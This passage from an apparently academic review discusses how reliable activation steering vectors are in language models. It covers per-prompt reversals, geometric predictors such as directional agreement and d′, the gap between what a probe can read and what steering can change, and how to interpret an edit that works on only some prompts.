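Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at effects on individual prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They made vectors for 40 sets of two-choice questions, most covering a single trait each, and measured how the model's preference for the intended answer changed with the vector's strength. On several sets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Sometimes the effects formed two clusters, one of them negative.

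Some of this variation came from the answer labels rather than the trait. Vectors often worked better when the intended answer had a particular label, such as "B" or "Yes", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples they used to make the vectors. Which label worked better differed between traits. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and they suggest that some traits may correspond to several separate behaviours within the model.

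They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The traits that were easiest to steer on the original prompts tended to be easiest on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, though, the vectors had less effect on the new prompts, and they carried over less well when the new instructions had already changed the model's behaviour.

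Braun (2025) investigated the causes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the same Llama model and 36 sets of questions. Braun made each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions, recording the average change in preference and the share of questions on which the preference moved the wrong way. That share was 29% to 43% overall, depending on how Braun worded the examples, and 3% to 50% for individual traits.

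These figures count every shift in the wrong direction, including shifts too small to change the answer. A vector with no systematic effect would move about half of the questions the wrong way, so a rate near 50% may mean that the vector has captured nothing. The separate clusters that Tan and colleagues found are better evidence of real reversals.

### What predicts reliability

Two geometric features of the examples predicted which vectors would be reliable. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that are averaged to make it. If two pairs of examples give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has length 5, but their average is (3, 0), which has length 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with each difference. The individual differences were about twice as long as the resulting vector for the traits that were easiest to steer,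 and more than four times as long for the hardest, because most of their content cancelled out.

The second feature is how well the vector separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun projected both groups onto the vector and calculated

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the group means are 1 and −1 and each group has a variance of 0.25, d′ is 4. If each variance is 4 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Higher d′ values were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

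Even for traits that were hard to steer, trained classifiers found directions other than the average difference that separated the two groups with little overlap. Braun also worded the examples in seven different ways. The resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they succeeded and failed on much the same traits. Braun concludes that some vectors are unreliable because the model doesn't represent the trait as a single direction, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

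Alternatively, a good direction may exist but the vector misses it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the squared length of each vector by the spread within the two groups of activations, and this ratio correlated with the average steering effect at 0.69 to 0.82. In artificial activations where they knew the true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the vector matched it. But their simulation assumed that a true direction exists, so it can't show that every trait has one.

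*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a vector can contain a harmful part. It identifies "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change in the vector has large and erratic effects on behaviour. These directions made up 1–5% of a vector's squared length, but steering along them alone pushed behaviour the wrong way in 53–100% of cases. Removing them improved the vector's effect on open-ended replies in all 25 conditions tested. Some reversals may therefore come from irrelevant detail in the vector rather than from the complexity of the trait.

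### Readable before an edit has any effect

A probe may also read a concept perfectly when steering along the probe's direction does nothing. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied how this gap develops during training, using six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested each model at eight points in its training, on four kinds of task, and measured three things:

- how well a probe could read the target variable from the activations;
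- how well the model's own output distinguished right answers from wrong ones;
- how far adding the probe's direction, at length one, raised the score of the right answer, compared with adding random directions of the same length.

The first two measures run from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model by step 1,000. The 12-billion-parameter model's own output scored 0.52 at first and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

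The edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it lowered the score of the right answer. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the benefit disappeared by the next checkpoint. About two of 48 results would pass the threshold by chance, so the four early decreases may be real, but the single improvement is weak evidence.

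The edit never clearly influenced behaviour in these models, although the title suggests that such influence emerges late. The late failures are more interesting because the largest model did the tasks well by the end of training, yet the edit still had no detectable effect. Early in training, the model could barely do the tasks, so there was little behaviour for an edit to change.

### Is the failure of the most direct edit informative?

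Adding a probe's direction to the activations is the shortest way to change what the probe reads. Xun argues that if this doesn't change the model's behaviour, anyone who claims that the concept controls behaviour has to explain why a more elaborate edit would succeed. Xun presents the failure as evidence against assuming that a good direction for reading is also good for steering, not as proof that steering is impossible.

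The argument works against that assumption. But the edit is only the most direct way to change the probe's output, and the model may use the concept differently. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives exactly c. Suppose the later layers instead add the coordinates, giving c + 2n. Raising c by 1 raises this sum by 1, so the model does use the concept. But steering along the probe's direction adds (1, −1), which leaves the sum unchanged. Adding (1, 0), the average difference between prompts with c = 1 and prompts with c = 0, would raise the sum by 1.

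Something similar happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions ranging from one that corrects for noise, as the probe in the example does, to the plain average difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using doses that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for probing was.

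*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with large effects on later computation made them much better for steering, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely partly on directions that have little effect on later layers. If an edit along an ordinary probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the concept.

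Another complication is that an edit's relative size can change during training. In Xun's largest model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so an edit of length one went from about 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. Xun also found no effect at other strengths, which makes it less likely that the edit was simply too small. But in the two largest models, random edits typically changed the score by about 0.03, twice the largest effect of the probe's direction in any model, so the test could have missed a small real effect.

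Xun also claims that later layers increasingly ignore the variable, because the effect of the edit stayed tiny relative to the growing component. This doesn't follow, because dividing the effect of a fixed edit by a growing number gives a smaller result even if the later layers remain just as sensitive.

### Other reasons an edit can fail

Sometimes an intervention fails because the direction captures the behaviour poorly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing three directions meant to capture a model's tendency to give in. Removing two of them, with probe scores of 0.63 and 0.71, made no difference to behaviour, although the first was clearly better than chance. Removing the third, with a score of 0.78, reduced how often the model gave in by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold score. Xun's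 probes were almost perfect, so weak probes can't explain those results.

An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a non-linear probe could detect five kinds of factual concept at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked at layer 22, where the concepts aligned with the model's output vectors. A researcher who tested only layer 15 might have concluded that the model didn't use the concepts. However, steering at layer 22 may have worked partly by raising word scores directly.

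A failed edit does count against the specific claim that changing this component, at this place and by this much, changes the behaviour on these prompts. To conclude that the model doesn't use the concept at all, a researcher would also have to rule out other directions, other layers and backup routes. If the result is an average, as Xun's is, an effect of zero could mean that the edit did nothing on any prompt, or that it helped on half of them and did equal harm on the rest.

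### An edit that works on 70 prompts out of 100

Suppose adding a vector to a model's activations makes its replies more casual on 70 of 100 prompts, changes nothing on 20, and makes them more formal on 10. On one view, this doesn't explain the model's behaviour, because anyone who understood the cause would know why it sometimes has the opposite effect. On another, it is a true explanation with a narrow scope, because the vector changed the tone on each of those 70 prompts.

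Woodward's minimal criterion supports the second view and extends it to the ten prompts where the effect reversed. The component made a difference on those prompts too, so it is a difference-maker on 80 in total. The first view is right to reject the stronger claim that this component is what makes the model casual, because that claim is wrong about 30 of the prompts.

The average can't settle which claim to make. If every change is 0.3 points on a casualness scale, the average effect is (70 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.3)/100 = 0.18. A vector that made every reply 0.18 points more casual would have the same average. The ten reversals could also arise in several ways:

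| Why ten replies became more formal | How to check |
|---|---|
| Those prompts ask for a reply in the opposite tone to the user's email | Change the instruction and see whether the effect changes direction |
| The vector has a second component that outweighs the first on those prompts | Steer with each component separately |
| The model samples its words at random, and those replies happened to come out formal | Generate the replies again several times |

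In the first case, the vector works through one mechanism, making the model treat the user's email as more casual. This explanation predicts the reversals, so they are evidence for it. The researcher can improve the original claim by restricting it to prompts that ask for a matching tone. They can also make a broader claim that covers all 80 prompts by describing the effect as a change in how the model reads the email. In the second case, there are two mechanisms, and the average doesn't describe either of them.

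Even if the vector made replies casual on all 100 prompts, it might do so through different mechanisms, adding slang to some replies and cutting the greeting from others. To find out, researchers would have to trace the effect through the later layers on both kinds of prompt.

The narrow-scope view should require researchers to describe the scope without referring to the outcome, then test that description on new prompts. If they could choose the scope after seeing the results, every edit that ever works would have a true explanation, because they could limit the scope to the prompts where it worked. New prompts are needed because ten prompts are likely to share some feature by chance if a researcher checks enough features. If the description correctly predicts where the effect will reverse, the explanation is narrow but sound. If no description does, the researcher is like the doctor treating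 patients with variant B, who can point to individual patients the treatment cured but can't predict whether it will help the next one.
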